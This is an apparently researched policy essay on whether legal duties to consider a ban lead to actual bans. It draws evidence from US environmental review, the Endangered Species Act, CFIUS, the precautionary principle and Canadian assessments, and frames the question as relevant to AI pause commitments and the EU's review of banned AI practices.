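# Do Duties to Consider a Ban Lead to Bans? Evidence from Environmental and Chemical Law, and What It Predicts for AI

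## Duties to consider a ban and how their effects are measured

A duty to consider a ban is an obligation to examine whether an activity, product or project should stop, with no obligation to stop it. Such duties are common in environmental and chemical law. For example, an agency may have to study a dam's effects on a river before approving the dam, or a committee may have to reconsider whether a pesticide should stay on sale. Similar duties now exist for artificial intelligence. The European Union must review its list of banned AI practices every year, and some AI developers have promised to consider a pause, meaning a temporary stop to the development or release of a model. The people who draft or campaign for such duties often hope for a prohibition, or ban, which is a binding rule or decision that the activity may not go ahead. How often does a ban follow, and does the duty contribute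 to it?

Suppose one law requires a minister to study whether to ban the sale of an industrial solvent, and another requires the minister to ban its sale on finding that it causes cancer. If the minister reads all the research, concludes in writing that the solvent causes cancer, and still allows its sale, the minister has obeyed the first law but broken the second.

### What a duty can contain

Lawyers call the cancer finding in the stricter law a trigger because the authority must act once it makes the finding. This shifts the dispute to whether the authority should make the finding. A minister who wants to avoid a ban can delay the finding by commissioning more studies and, if the law sets no deadline, can do so indefinitely without breaking the law.

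A deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. Those depend on the default, meaning what happens if the authority decides nothing. Under most laws the activity continues, but under some it stops or never starts. The default also determines who gains from delay. The solvent's makers benefit from a slow review if they can sell it until the minister acts, but they will press for a quick one if they can't sell it until the minister approves it.

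Duties to consider a ban also differ in who decides. It may be the agency that wants to build a dam, a regulator with no stake in the project, a minister, or a conference of governments that needs a vote or a consensus. In AI it is often the company developing the model, which would lose sales if it decided not to proceed. The developer writes its own rules in a published safety framework, which sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards and when the developer would not proceed. The rules centre on dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make weapons or attack computer systems.

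Some duties require the authority to publish its reasons. If a minister has to explain in print why a carcinogen remains on sale, opponents can quote the explanation and a court can test it. Whether a court can hear the case is a separate question. If it can, it may vacate (cancel) a rule or an approval. But when the law imposes only a duty to consider, the judge can decide only whether the authority considered. An agency that loses such a case over a dam, for example, can redo the study properly and approve the dam again.

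### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Many duties to consider borrow their language from the precautionary principle, but a law that cites the principle does not necessarily favour bans. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, cite a catalogue of 19 interpretations of the principle and reduce them to three main versions, which differ considerably in what they require.

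Under the mildest version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In the best-known wording, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is what the term plainly means when used alone. An authority may still decline to act for other reasons, such as a ban costing too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this version an argumentative reading, which limits the arguments that count in a decision but prescribes no action. Wiener and Rogers complain that it "does not answer the real question", which is what to do. At most it creates a duty to consider, and strictly it does not require anyone to open a review.

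Under a stronger version, uncertainty justifies action. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists stated that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures should follow even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. This version requires action but leaves the choice of measure open, and a warning label or an exposure limit might be enough. It therefore also creates only a duty to consider a ban.

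The most aggressive version prohibits an activity by default until its proponent, the person or firm that wants to go ahead, proves it safe. The authority considers whether to lift that prohibition. Critics object that nobody can prove absolute safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the proponent need only meet some threshold of proof, and that the rule gives firms a reason to investigate their own products, whereas a firm whose product is legal until someone proves harm may prefer not to look. The height of the threshold matters a great deal, and Wiener and Rogers warn that too demanding a standard means over-regulation.

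European law applies both defaults under the precautionary principle. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) started from the mild version and added that measures should be proportionate and that authorities should weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting. It said that sometimes "the right answer may be not to act", and that a total ban would be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reported that most experts do not read the principle as calling for bans or for a reversed burden of proof. But the Commission also noted that countries which require approval before sale treat a product as dangerous until its maker shows otherwise. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, this rule applies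 to medicines, pesticides and food additives, while for most other products consumers must demonstrate the danger.

Wiener and Rogers describe the choice of default as one between false negatives, where a product that passed as safe turns out to be harmful, and false positives, where regulators restrict something harmless. If an authority does nothing, the default determines which of these errors it makes.

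### Counting the effects

Refusal is the most visible effect a duty to consider a ban can have, but probably not the most common. An applicant may withdraw a proposal or change it to get it approved. The review may delay the work, sometimes long enough to end it. Other people may never make proposals they expect to fail. Facts that one authority uncovers but does not act on may also lead a legislature or a foreign regulator to impose a ban years later.

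The measured effect depends heavily on which outcome a researcher counts. The best example is environmental impact assessment, the study of a project's likely environmental effects before authorities decide whether to approve it. Fonseca and Gibson (2021), in *Why are projects rarely rejected in environmental impact assessments?*, observe that authorities approve almost every project they assess, though often with requirements to reduce the damage. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, reviewed the older research on what assessments change. Several British studies had found that designs changed in roughly half to two-thirds of cases, though many of the changes were minor.

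One study in that review followed 40 British planning decisions. Planning officers credited the assessment with "substantial" or "considerable" influence on their recommendations in 35% of cases. Asked whether the decision would have gone the other way without an assessment, the same officers named one case, or 3%. In 47% of cases they thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision. The 3% figure comes closest to what a refusal is supposed to measure, but it too rests on officers' guesses about what would have happened without an assessment. The 35% figure is more doubtful, because where officers reported more than marginal influence, their own written summaries did not support it.

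Most published records give only the refusal rate, a simpler measure, which is the share of completed reviews that end in a refusal. It leaves out every proposal that someone withdrew, changed or never made. An invented example shows how large this omission can be. Suppose that, without any duty, developers in some country would have proposed 100 projects in a year and built 96 of them, while the other four would have failed for commercial reasons. Then a duty to review comes into force.

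| What happens to the project | Number | Projects the duty stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The developer expects a refusal and never files | 10 | 10 |
| The developer withdraws, files again next year and wins approval | 12 | 0 |
| The developer withdraws and gives up because the market has turned | 4 | 0 |
| The developer withdraws and gives up after officials signal a refusal | 4 | 4 |
| The authority refuses | 2 | 2 |
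| The authority approves after changes | 30 | 0 |
| The authority approves as filed | 38 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 16 |

The authority completes 70 reviews that year and refuses two projects, a refusal rate of just under 3%. But the duty stops 16 of 100 projects and alters up to 30 more. The refusal rate therefore leaves out most of the review's effect and doesn't prove that the review is a formality.

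A defender of the duty can overstate its effect by counting every withdrawal as a success. Refusals and withdrawals account for 22 of the 90 projects on file (24%), but only six projects (7%) stopped because of the review. Twelve of the withdrawals were delays, and four would have happened without the review. Neither count includes the ten projects that nobody filed.

Few registers record why applicants withdraw. An exception outside environmental law is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 counts 207 notices of proposed deals. The parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, most often after asking for time to consider the committee's security terms. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven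 because either the committee could find no terms that would remove the risk or the parties would not accept the terms offered. The committee cleared a further 15 notices only with binding security conditions, and the president prohibited two deals.

Prohibitions made up about 1% of notices. Adding all withdrawals raises the share to 30%, while adding only the deals abandoned over security concerns raises it to a little over 4%. The last figure is the most defensible, and calculating it requires the column of reasons. A deal that is withdrawn and refiled counts twice, so the shares of actual deals are somewhat higher.

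No register records the deals that never reached the committee. Legal scholars know the same problem from studying lawsuits. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* traces the idea to a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whose lasting insight was that some cases are more likely to settle than others, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a random sample of all disputes. Completed reviews are not a random sample of proposals either. If developers could predict an authority's decisions perfectly, none would file a project that would be refused, so the refusal rate would be zero under both the strictest regulator and one that approved everything.

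Competition authorities have tried hardest to measure deterrence. *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a literature review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, also notes that a small caseload may mean either that the authority misses offences or that it deters them. Surveys in the review suggest that merger control leads firms to abandon 4–18% of potential mergers and to restructure 2–15%. A 2007 survey of lawyers, conducted for Britain's Office of Fair Trading and summarised by VoxEU, found that firms abandoned or altered about five mergers for every one that the authorities blocked or modified. This ratio is probably a lower bound.

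That five-to-one ratio is not a sound basis for estimates in environmental or AI law. The review itself casts doubt on using any fixed multiplier to estimate invisible interventions from visible ones. Merger authorities also block deals often enough for firms to fear them, while an agency that must consider a refusal but has never issued one is much less of a deterrent. For impact assessment, Cashmore and colleagues found evidence that an effective system discourages the worst proposals, but thought the effect extremely difficult to quantify.

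### Political will as a common cause

Even a perfect count would not show whether duties cause bans, because legislatures write strong duties when voters are alarmed, and alarmed voters also want bans. Suppose one country gives its regulator a strong duty, with a trigger, a deadline and access to the courts, and bans five chemicals in the following decade. Its neighbour passes a vague duty and bans none. The first country might have banned the same five chemicals with no duty at all.

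Cashmore and colleagues describe the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which introduced impact assessment, as primarily a political response to a surge of public concern. That concern, as well as the statute, could have led American agencies to refuse or redesign projects in the years that followed, so the statute's own effect may be hard to isolate.

The bias can also run the other way. A legislature with enough votes for a ban can pass one without first creating a duty to consider it. Duties to consider may therefore be more common in places and on subjects where support for a ban fell short, making them look less effective than they are.

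Comparing whole countries does little to separate the effect of a law from the effect of public mood. Wiener and Rogers found that Europe was not consistently more cautious than the United States, contrary to common belief, even though Europe has written the precautionary principle into its treaties and the United States has not adopted it as a general rule. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef and milk, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease in donated blood. None of the five kinds of explanation they tested, including differences in legal systems, accounted for the whole pattern. Caution depended more on the particular risk than on the regulatory regime. Their evidence is a set of cases rather than a random sample of risks, but it gives reason to doubt that a general principle written into law has much effect by itself.

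Narrower comparisons isolate a duty's effect better. One authority may handle similar products under two procedures in the same years, with the same voters. A court may interpret a statute in a way its drafters did not foresee, which changes the duty without any change in what the legislature wants. Amendments are less useful because the alarm that leads a legislature to strengthen a law can also produce the bans that follow. Perhaps the most informative case is a ban that takes effect because an agency missed a deadline, since no one in office had to want the ban at that time, although the deadline itself needed support when it was set, often years earlier.

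## Environmental review and species consultation for United States federal projects

Large federal projects in the United States often fall under two environmental laws. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed on 1 January 1970, requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of whatever it plans to build, fund or approve, but leaves the decision to the agency. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 also requires a study, but it forbids the agency to proceed if the project would threaten the survival of a protected species. The same agencies have worked under both laws for half a century, so comparing the two gives some idea of what a prohibition adds to a duty to consider.

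### The steps of a NEPA review

NEPA also covers private projects that need a federal permit, federal money or federal land. A company that wants to run a pipeline across a national forest can't start digging until an agency has reviewed and approved the plan. This favours the project's opponents, because the pipeline isn't built unless the agency acts.

The agency first decides how much study the project needs. If the project belongs to a category that normally does no significant harm, the agency applies a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. If the harm is probably not significant, or its significance is unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that it must by law finish within one year. The assessment ends either in a finding of no significant impact, after which the project may go ahead, or in a decision to write a full environmental impact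 statement. Projects with foreseeable significant effects need a full statement. Agencies have two years to finish one, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex (Zapatka and Landau, 2026, *NEPA by the Numbers*).

To prepare a full environmental impact statement, the agency announces its plan to do so, asks the public what to study and publishes a draft. After public comments and meetings, it publishes a final version that responds to the comments. The statement compares the proposal with alternatives, including "no action", which for a proposed dam means not building it. This comparison is NEPA's equivalent of a duty to consider a ban. Since 2023 the statute has also required agencies to analyse any environmental harm that would result from not going ahead. Finally, the agency issues a record of decision explaining which alternative it chose and why. It may choose "no action", but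 NEPA does not require it to, however much damage the statement predicts.

Few projects get a full statement. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports an official estimate that about 95% of reviews are exclusions, under 5% are assessments and under 1% are full statements. Zapatka and Landau found that exclusions made up 91% of some 32,000 energy-related reviews. Struthers, Arnold and colleagues found that the Forest Service wrote full statements for only 1.9% of the 33,976 decisions it made between 2005 and 2018. Agencies therefore fully compare a project with doing nothing in a small minority of cases, although these tend to be the largest projects.

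### How the courts enforced the procedure but not the outcome

NEPA has no provision for lawsuits. According to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023), nobody mentioned court review of the required environmental studies when Congress debated the law, and the courts introduced it themselves. In 1971 opponents of a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, challenged Atomic Energy Commission rules that let its licensing boards ignore environmental questions no one had raised. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the Commission. It held that judges could enforce NEPA's procedures strictly, and that an agency had to weigh environmental harm in its decision, not just attach a report to the file. But it added that judges probably could not reverse the decision unless the agency had weighed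 that harm arbitrarily. The Commission rewrote its rules, and the power station opened in 1975.

In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), a dispute over low-income housing on Manhattan's Upper West Side, the Supreme Court considered how much weight an agency should give the environment. The housing department had looked at other sites and rejected them because moving the project would delay the homes by two years or more. An appeals court thought the delay should not outweigh environmental concerns. The Supreme Court reversed because the department had considered the environmental consequences and NEPA required no more.

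The Supreme Court went further in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer, and opponents argued that the agency first needed a complete plan for limiting the damage. The Court rejected this argument, saying that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if its environmental study had predicted the loss of the entire herd, because NEPA prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Nobody ever built the resort.

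The latest of these rulings, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah. Seven counties wanted it to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, where lorries haul the oil over mountain passes. A new railway needs the approval of the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency. The Board published a draft impact statement in October 2020, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and issued a final statement of over 3,600 pages in August 2021. The Board identified significant harm in the statement, including disruption to wetlands, but approved the line in December 2021 because it concluded that the transport and economic benefits outweighed the damage.

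A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Board should have looked harder at the extra drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would encourage. It vacated the statement and the approval. In May 2025 all eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse, though three did not join the majority's reasoning. The majority held that the Board had to study only the railway itself, not separate wells and refineries that it does not regulate. It also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of a study.

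The majority's view on remedies may matter more. Even if an environmental impact statement falls short, a court need not vacate the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might reject the project after further study. That is hard to show when the agency has already approved the project. Before this ruling, opponents who found a gap in a statement could often hope to halt construction until the agency filled it.

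The majority noted in passing that an applicant whom an agency turns down can also sue. The applicant may argue that the agency gave the environment too much weight, or that the agency's own statute did not allow it to consider the environment at all. NEPA therefore requires an agency to study "no action", but whether the agency may lawfully refuse a project on environmental grounds depends largely on other laws.

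Construction of the Uinta Basin Railway had not begun more than three years after the Board approved it, a delay the Supreme Court blamed on the appeals court's ruling. Counting only refusals would miss this delay, because the project was approved.

### The rules in late 2026

Until 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, set common rules for every agency. President Trump ordered a revision of those rules on 20 January 2025, and the Council withdrew them that spring. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The newsletter More Than Just Parks, which opposes the changes, reports in *Writing the Public Out of Public Lands* that six sets of new procedures appeared on a single day in July 2025. They took effect immediately, before the public could comment. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that the public had only 30 days to respond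 to several hundred pages of changes at 16 agencies.

The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, moved from binding regulations to guidance that it can easily change. The Clean Air Task Force (CATF 2025), a non-profit that wants energy projects to move faster, opposed this because developers would be less sure what the department required. The Environmental Protection Agency published an update to its own procedures on 25 June 2026. In response, the attorneys general of California and other states argued that Congress had intended "action-forcing procedures" and a thorough review of each project.

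The statute remains in force, as do the limits that Congress added in 2023, including a general limit of 150 pages for a full statement. Agencies must still do the study, and opponents can still sue if they don't. But opponents have fewer detailed rules to base a lawsuit on, and winning is less likely to stop a project. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reports that of the 32 NEPA cases federal appeals courts decided in 2025, agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six. Some of those rulings came before *Seven County*, so it is too early to measure that decision's effect.

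### Lawsuits, delay and the missing count of refusals

Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects for which agencies completed full environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2018. Before construction, opponents sued over 28% of the projects, and 89% of the disputed projects faced a NEPA claim. The share that faced lawsuits was nearly two-thirds for solar projects, half for pipelines, 38% for wind farms and 31% for power lines.

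In a 2020 review of 1,499 federal court cases, John Ruple and Kayla Race concluded that the burden of NEPA litigation "may be overstated", since only about one decision in 450 faced a legal challenge. This is compatible with Bennon and Wilson's seemingly opposite finding because Ruple and Race counted lawsuits against all NEPA decisions, most of which are exclusions that nobody contests, while Bennon and Wilson looked only at large projects with full statements.

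Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects in a small group, most of them probably very large, so that rate does not apply to solar farms in general. About 95% of American solar capacity stands on private land, and Zapatka and Landau cite research showing that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full environmental impact statement.

No one appears to have counted how often agencies chose "no action". GAO reports that agencies do not routinely track even how many exclusions and assessments they complete. A count would also be hard to interpret. For example, when an agency reviews an existing plan for grazing on public land, "no action" usually means that grazing continues under the old plan. The refusal rate under NEPA is therefore unknown, though it is known for some of the countries whose assessments end in a formal approval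 or refusal.

Agencies do sometimes choose "no action". In 2020, under President Trump, the Interior Department approved the Ambler Road, a proposed 211-mile industrial road to a mining district in northern Alaska. After a lawsuit and a further study, the department chose "no action" in 2024 under President Biden. President Trump approved the road again in October 2025. The further study gave the Biden administration an occasion to refuse the road, but the decision changed with the administration even though the law required a study throughout.

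There is better evidence that reviews change projects. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 full statements spanning 22 years. Agencies altered the alternatives in 78 of them and credited public comments in 69 of those. They changed their plans for limiting damage in 45 cases and credited comments in all 45. They switched to a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104 cases, or about 20%, although the study's summary also gives a figure of 11%. Agencies have reasons to flatter the people who commented, so comments probably caused a smaller share of the changes than agencies credited to them, but the changes themselves are easier to verify.

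Lawsuits can also change projects, because developers will pay to avoid being sued. Bennon and Wilson describe how the planners of Boston's "Big Dig", a huge road tunnel project, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset its effects, and these accounted for half of the project's cost. In Los Angeles, a court halted the Century Freeway in 1972, although hardly anyone involved thought it should not be built. The state settled in 1979, and the road opened in 1993 at a cost of about $2.2 billion, against an original budget of $500 million.

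Fewer than half of Bennon and Wilson's 355 projects were in operation when they finished their study. The rest cannot all be attributed to NEPA, because large projects also fail for lack of money or political support, and some were still waiting to start. Privately financed energy projects had more lawsuits and more cancellations than publicly financed transport projects, but also a higher rate of completion. If lawsuits were the main reason projects go unbuilt, the sectors with the most lawsuits should complete the smallest share of their projects. A likely explanation for this pattern is that private investors decide sooner than governments whether to build or give up.

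Bennon and Wilson's sample also leaves out projects that developers dropped before the statement was complete, or that nobody proposed. Agencies completed 1,776 full statements in 1976, 577 in 1984, and between 120 and 167 a year in the period the sample covers. Bennon and Wilson attribute part of this decline to agencies pursuing fewer damaging projects, and part to agencies shaping projects to stay below the threshold for a full statement. The first would be a real gain for the environment, and possibly a large one. The second might also be a gain if the agency made the project less harmful, but not if it only split one large project into several smaller ones on paper. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

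### The prohibition in the Endangered Species Act

Under the Endangered Species Act, an expert body makes the critical finding, rather than the agency that wants the project. An agency whose project may affect a protected species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which covers land and freshwater species, or the National Marine Fisheries Service, which covers marine species and most fish that migrate between rivers and the sea, such as salmon. If the expert body agrees that the project is unlikely to do harm, the consultation ends informally. Otherwise a formal consultation follows, normally limited to 135 days, and ends in a biological opinion on whether the project would "jeopardise" the species, meaning appreciably reduce its chances of survival and recovery in the wild. The opinion also covers damage to habitat that the government has designated as critical.

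A finding of jeopardy is a trigger because the agency cannot lawfully proceed as planned. The expert body must suggest "reasonable and prudent alternatives", changes that would avoid jeopardy and that the developer can afford and carry out. If none exist, the project must stop unless a committee of senior officials exempts it.

A separate expert body seems to make a difference. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) compared agencies' predictions about their own projects with the marine service's conclusions. The two matched 79% of the time. When they differed, the agency had predicted less harm in 71% of cases. In 22 consultations, an agency expected no harm to a species and the marine service found jeopardy. Evans and colleagues worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a group that campaigns for the Act, and assumed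 that the marine service was right in each dispute. Even so, agencies judging their own projects would have missed these jeopardy findings.

### How rare findings of jeopardy are

The most cited study of the Act's effects, *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision* (Malcom and Li, 2015), covers all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015, of which 6,829 were formal. The service found jeopardy twice and stopped no project. Li (2017) told Congress in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li* that the median informal consultation took 13 days and the median formal consultation took 62.

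Earlier figures were very different. High Country News, a magazine about the American West, gives rates for two earlier periods, and Li's testimony gives the 1987–91 counts from a 1992 study. HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act* reports 173 findings for 1979–81, and Defenders of Wildlife (2016) reports that only two of those projects were cancelled or withdrawn.

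| Agency and period | All consultations | Formal | Jeopardy findings | Share of formal | Share of all | Projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1979–81 | – | – | 173 | 8.9% | – | 2 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–91 | 73,560 | about 2,000 | 350 | 17.5% | 0.5% | 18 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–15 | 88,290 | 6,829 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 0 |
| National Marine Fisheries Service, 2000–17 | 24,893 | 4,934 | 72 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0 |

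Writers often confuse the two percentage columns. The marine service's 0.3% jeopardy rate is a share of all consultations, and the comparable rate for the Fish and Wildlife Service in 2008–15 is 0.002%, not 0.03%. Formal consultations are the better denominator because an informal consultation cannot end in a finding of jeopardy. The share of consultations that became formal also varied widely, from under 3% in 1987–91 to 20% at the marine service, which distorts comparisons based on all consultations.

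The 17.5% rate for 1987–91 also depends heavily on just two consultations, which Li notes produced 63% of the 350 findings. Each evidently covered a great many projects. Counting each of the two once lowers the rate to roughly 7% of formal consultations. That is close to the 8.9% of a decade earlier, so the late 1980s were probably not unusually severe. But the 7% rate is still more than 200 times the rate for 2008–15.

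The later figure may be slightly too low. For *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms*, Owen (2012) read 4,048 biological opinions on fish from 2005 to 2009. The Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in 7.2% of its opinions, or 2.4% excluding a Utah office that made such findings unusually often until November 2008. Malcom and Li's data begin in January 2008 but contain only two jeopardy findings nationwide, which is odd if the Utah office was still making them that year. The service's database may have missed some or recorded them differently. A few dozen missing findings would raise the rate well above 0.03%, but not close to 7%.

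The law stopped no project, but it still burdened some people. One of the two findings concerned the delta smelt, a small fish in California, and under the alternatives, farmers sometimes received less irrigation water. The other concerned fire retardant that the Forest Service wanted to drop on national forests. The Forest Service revised its plan, and the Fish and Wildlife Service then withdrew its objection.

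### Early changes or reluctant regulators

Findings of jeopardy may have become rare because developers now change their projects in time to avoid them, which would mean the prohibition works so well that it seldom has to be used. Or the Fish and Wildlife Service may be avoiding such findings, in which case it has in effect turned the prohibition back into a duty to consider.

There is good evidence of early changes to projects. Owen looked closely at 138 of the opinions and found that in 96% of them the expert bodies expected the project to harm or kill some protected animals. When they expected habitat damage to cause the harm, they almost always attached conditions, such as requiring developers to replant vegetation that shades streams or to avoid working in seasons when the fish were present. Biologists told Owen that they also routinely asked agencies to alter projects before any opinion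 existed. Li gives the example of the Army Corps of Engineers, which drew up a conservation plan for the lower Mississippi in 2013 and committed to it five months later, during a consultation on its flood control and navigation work. The Fish and Wildlife Service then found no jeopardy. A spokesman for the service told High Country News that this kind of cooperation explained the decline in jeopardy findings.

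But early changes cannot easily explain the whole decline. The Army Corps and the Forest Service consult both expert bodies, so if they had learned to design harmless projects, the marine service should have found jeopardy less often too. Evans and colleagues found that the marine service's rate stayed level from 2000 to 2017. The comparison is imperfect because the marine service deals with different species and with unusually broad decisions, such as fishery plans and the approval of pesticides. Owen's figures for fish also complicate it, because the marine service found jeopardy in 0.54% of opinions in 2005–09, a lower rate than the Fish and Wildlife Service's. Still, such a large drop at only one of the two bodies suggests that something changed inside the Fish and Wildlife Service.

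The quality of the Fish and Wildlife Service's work supports the same conclusion. *Same law, diverging practice* (Evansen, Li and Malcom, 2020) compared over 120 consultations by the two services on Army Corps projects that could affect sea turtles in Florida. The species, applicant, state and years were the same, which removes most other explanations for a difference. The study scored each document against the services' shared handbook, and the marine service's documents were 1.4 times as likely to get higher scores for completeness. In some informal consultations, a Fish and Wildlife office put an approval sticker on the agency's request and provided no analysis. The Fish and Wildlife Service handles far more consultations on similar funding, so overwork may explain the lower scores as well as reluctance does. In either case, it would have missed some projects that deserved a finding.

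Some individual decisions are also hard to explain by early changes. In 2012 the Fish and Wildlife Service urged the government to reject a solar plant in the Mojave Desert because it would cut a corridor between populations of desert tortoises. Two years later the service concluded that the same plant would not jeopardise the tortoises. Of the 138 opinions Owen read closely, 44 predicted net damage to habitat, and none of those 44 found jeopardy. Each described the damage as minor, even where it said that the species was losing its habitat through many small losses. An appeals court accepted this reasoning for a development that would destroy more than 230 acres of critical habitat, because the area was less than 1% of the total.

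Li, who defends the Act, accepts both explanations. Li thinks that agencies have learned to plan better, but that this can't account for every controversial project over seven years, and that political pressure and budget cuts probably led the service to approve some projects that needed further changes. This seems right. The prohibition gives biologists leverage to obtain conditions, which probably help most species more than an occasional refusal would. But it also makes a finding against a project difficult for the official who has to defend it, and the Act lets the service avoid that difficulty by calling the harm small. How much of the decline comes from each cause is unknown. Finding out would require comparing the first drafts of a large sample of projects with the versions the service approved.

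### When the prohibition did stop a project

The Tellico Dam in Tennessee is the clearest case of a prohibition that took effect, because courts halted it under both laws. In 1972 a court stopped construction under NEPA because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency building the dam, had not written an adequate impact statement. TVA wrote one, and the court let work resume in late 1973. That same year a biologist discovered the snail darter, a small fish then known to live only in the stretch of river the dam would flood. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1975, and opponents sued again.

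The dam was nearly complete when the case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) that TVA could not finish it. The Court held that the Act forbade federal agencies to wipe out a protected species and made no exception for money already spent. Further study, which had solved TVA's problem under NEPA, could not solve this one.

Congress responded within months by creating the committee that can grant exemptions, soon nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can decide whether a species lives or dies. Five of its seven members must vote in favour. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, concluding that the dam was not worth finishing even on economic grounds. Later that year Congress exempted the dam through a clause in a spending bill, and TVA closed the gates that November. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some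 of the fish to other rivers and found more elsewhere.

Counting from the Supreme Court's ruling, the prohibition delayed the dam by about as long as NEPA had. But TVA could end the NEPA delay itself by completing a report, whereas ending the delay under the Endangered Species Act took a majority vote in Congress to override the law for one dam, after a committee designed to grant exemptions had declined. Few projects have enough support to win such a vote. By 2017 the committee had met three times and granted two exemptions, according to Li, and no agency had asked for one since 1992. Li takes this as a sign that ordinary consultation resolves nearly all conflicts, but the committee also has little to do when the wildlife agencies seldom find that a project would jeopardize a species.

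The committee met again on 31 March 2026 to consider oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2025 the marine service had found that ships serving the industry were likely to jeopardise Rice's whale, of which perhaps 50 remain, and had set out alternatives under which drilling could continue. The committee exempted the entire industry across the Gulf from all the Act's requirements, even though the finding had not stopped the drilling. It voted unanimously after about 15 minutes, according to Wyner (2026), in *Don't let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, a page from the campaign group Earthjustice Action. Earlier exemptions had concerned a dam and a set of timber sales.

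The exemption also ended a lawsuit over the science. Opponents had challenged the marine service's 2025 opinion, which they thought underestimated the harm. On 25 June 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed the case as moot because the opinion no longer governed anything (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The judge did not decide whether the opinion was sound (Jones, 2026, *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*). In November another court ended a fourth such case, by WORLD's count (*Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling*, 2026). A group of House Democrats has introduced a bill to cancel the exemption, which would need a majority in Congress, as did the law that exempted the Tellico Dam.

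## Assessments that end in approval or refusal in Canada, Brazil, South Africa, Chile and Britain

In many other countries, an environmental assessment ends with an authority formally approving or refusing the project. The authority can refuse a project because of what the assessment found, whereas an American agency usually needs a law other than NEPA to do so. The authority still has only a duty to consider, because it may approve a mine or an oil field however much damage the assessors predict. But a refusal is a distinct legal decision, so researchers can count refusals and read the reasons for them.

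### What happened to 86 Canadian projects

The clearest count comes from Canada. In *The Fate of Projects*, Orenstein (2018) examined all 86 projects on the federal assessment register whose reviews had ended by 1 October 2018. Another 77 reviews were still under way. Orenstein worked for the Canada West Foundation, a think tank that wanted to know whether the process was driving investment out of the country.

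| Outcome | Projects | Share of the 60 completed reviews | Share of all 86 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approved | 57 | 95% | 66.3% |
| Government refused | 3 | 5% | 3.5% |
| Developer ended the review | 21 | – | 24.4% |
| Not explained | 5 | – | 5.8% |

The approval rate is 95% of completed reviews but only about 66% of all the projects. Orenstein does not explain what happened to five of the projects, and excluding them raises the 66% to 70%. Another 28 projects went ahead without a full assessment because the federal agency thought it understood their effects well enough. Counting those as approvals gives 85 approvals among 114 projects, or 75%.

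The number of projects the review stopped depends on why 21 developers withdrew. Orenstein found that their reasons varied enormously. The developer of Aurora LNG, a gas export terminal in British Columbia, withdrew because market conditions worsened, and the developer of a chromite mine in Ontario withdrew because the logistical problems were too large. The company behind the Energy East oil pipeline withdrew partly out of frustration with the review and partly for lack of political support. The review stopped three of the 86 projects if it caused none of the withdrawals, and 24, or 28%, if it caused all of them. The true figure is probably well below 28%, since the review contributed to only one of these three withdrawals and was not the only cause of that one.

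Orenstein argues that we should expect a high approval rate for completed reviews, because developers have years to find and fix problems before the decision. The average review took 41 months and the longest took more than ten years. This is a fair defence of the 95% approval rate, but it would be stronger with evidence of what developers changed, which the count does not include.

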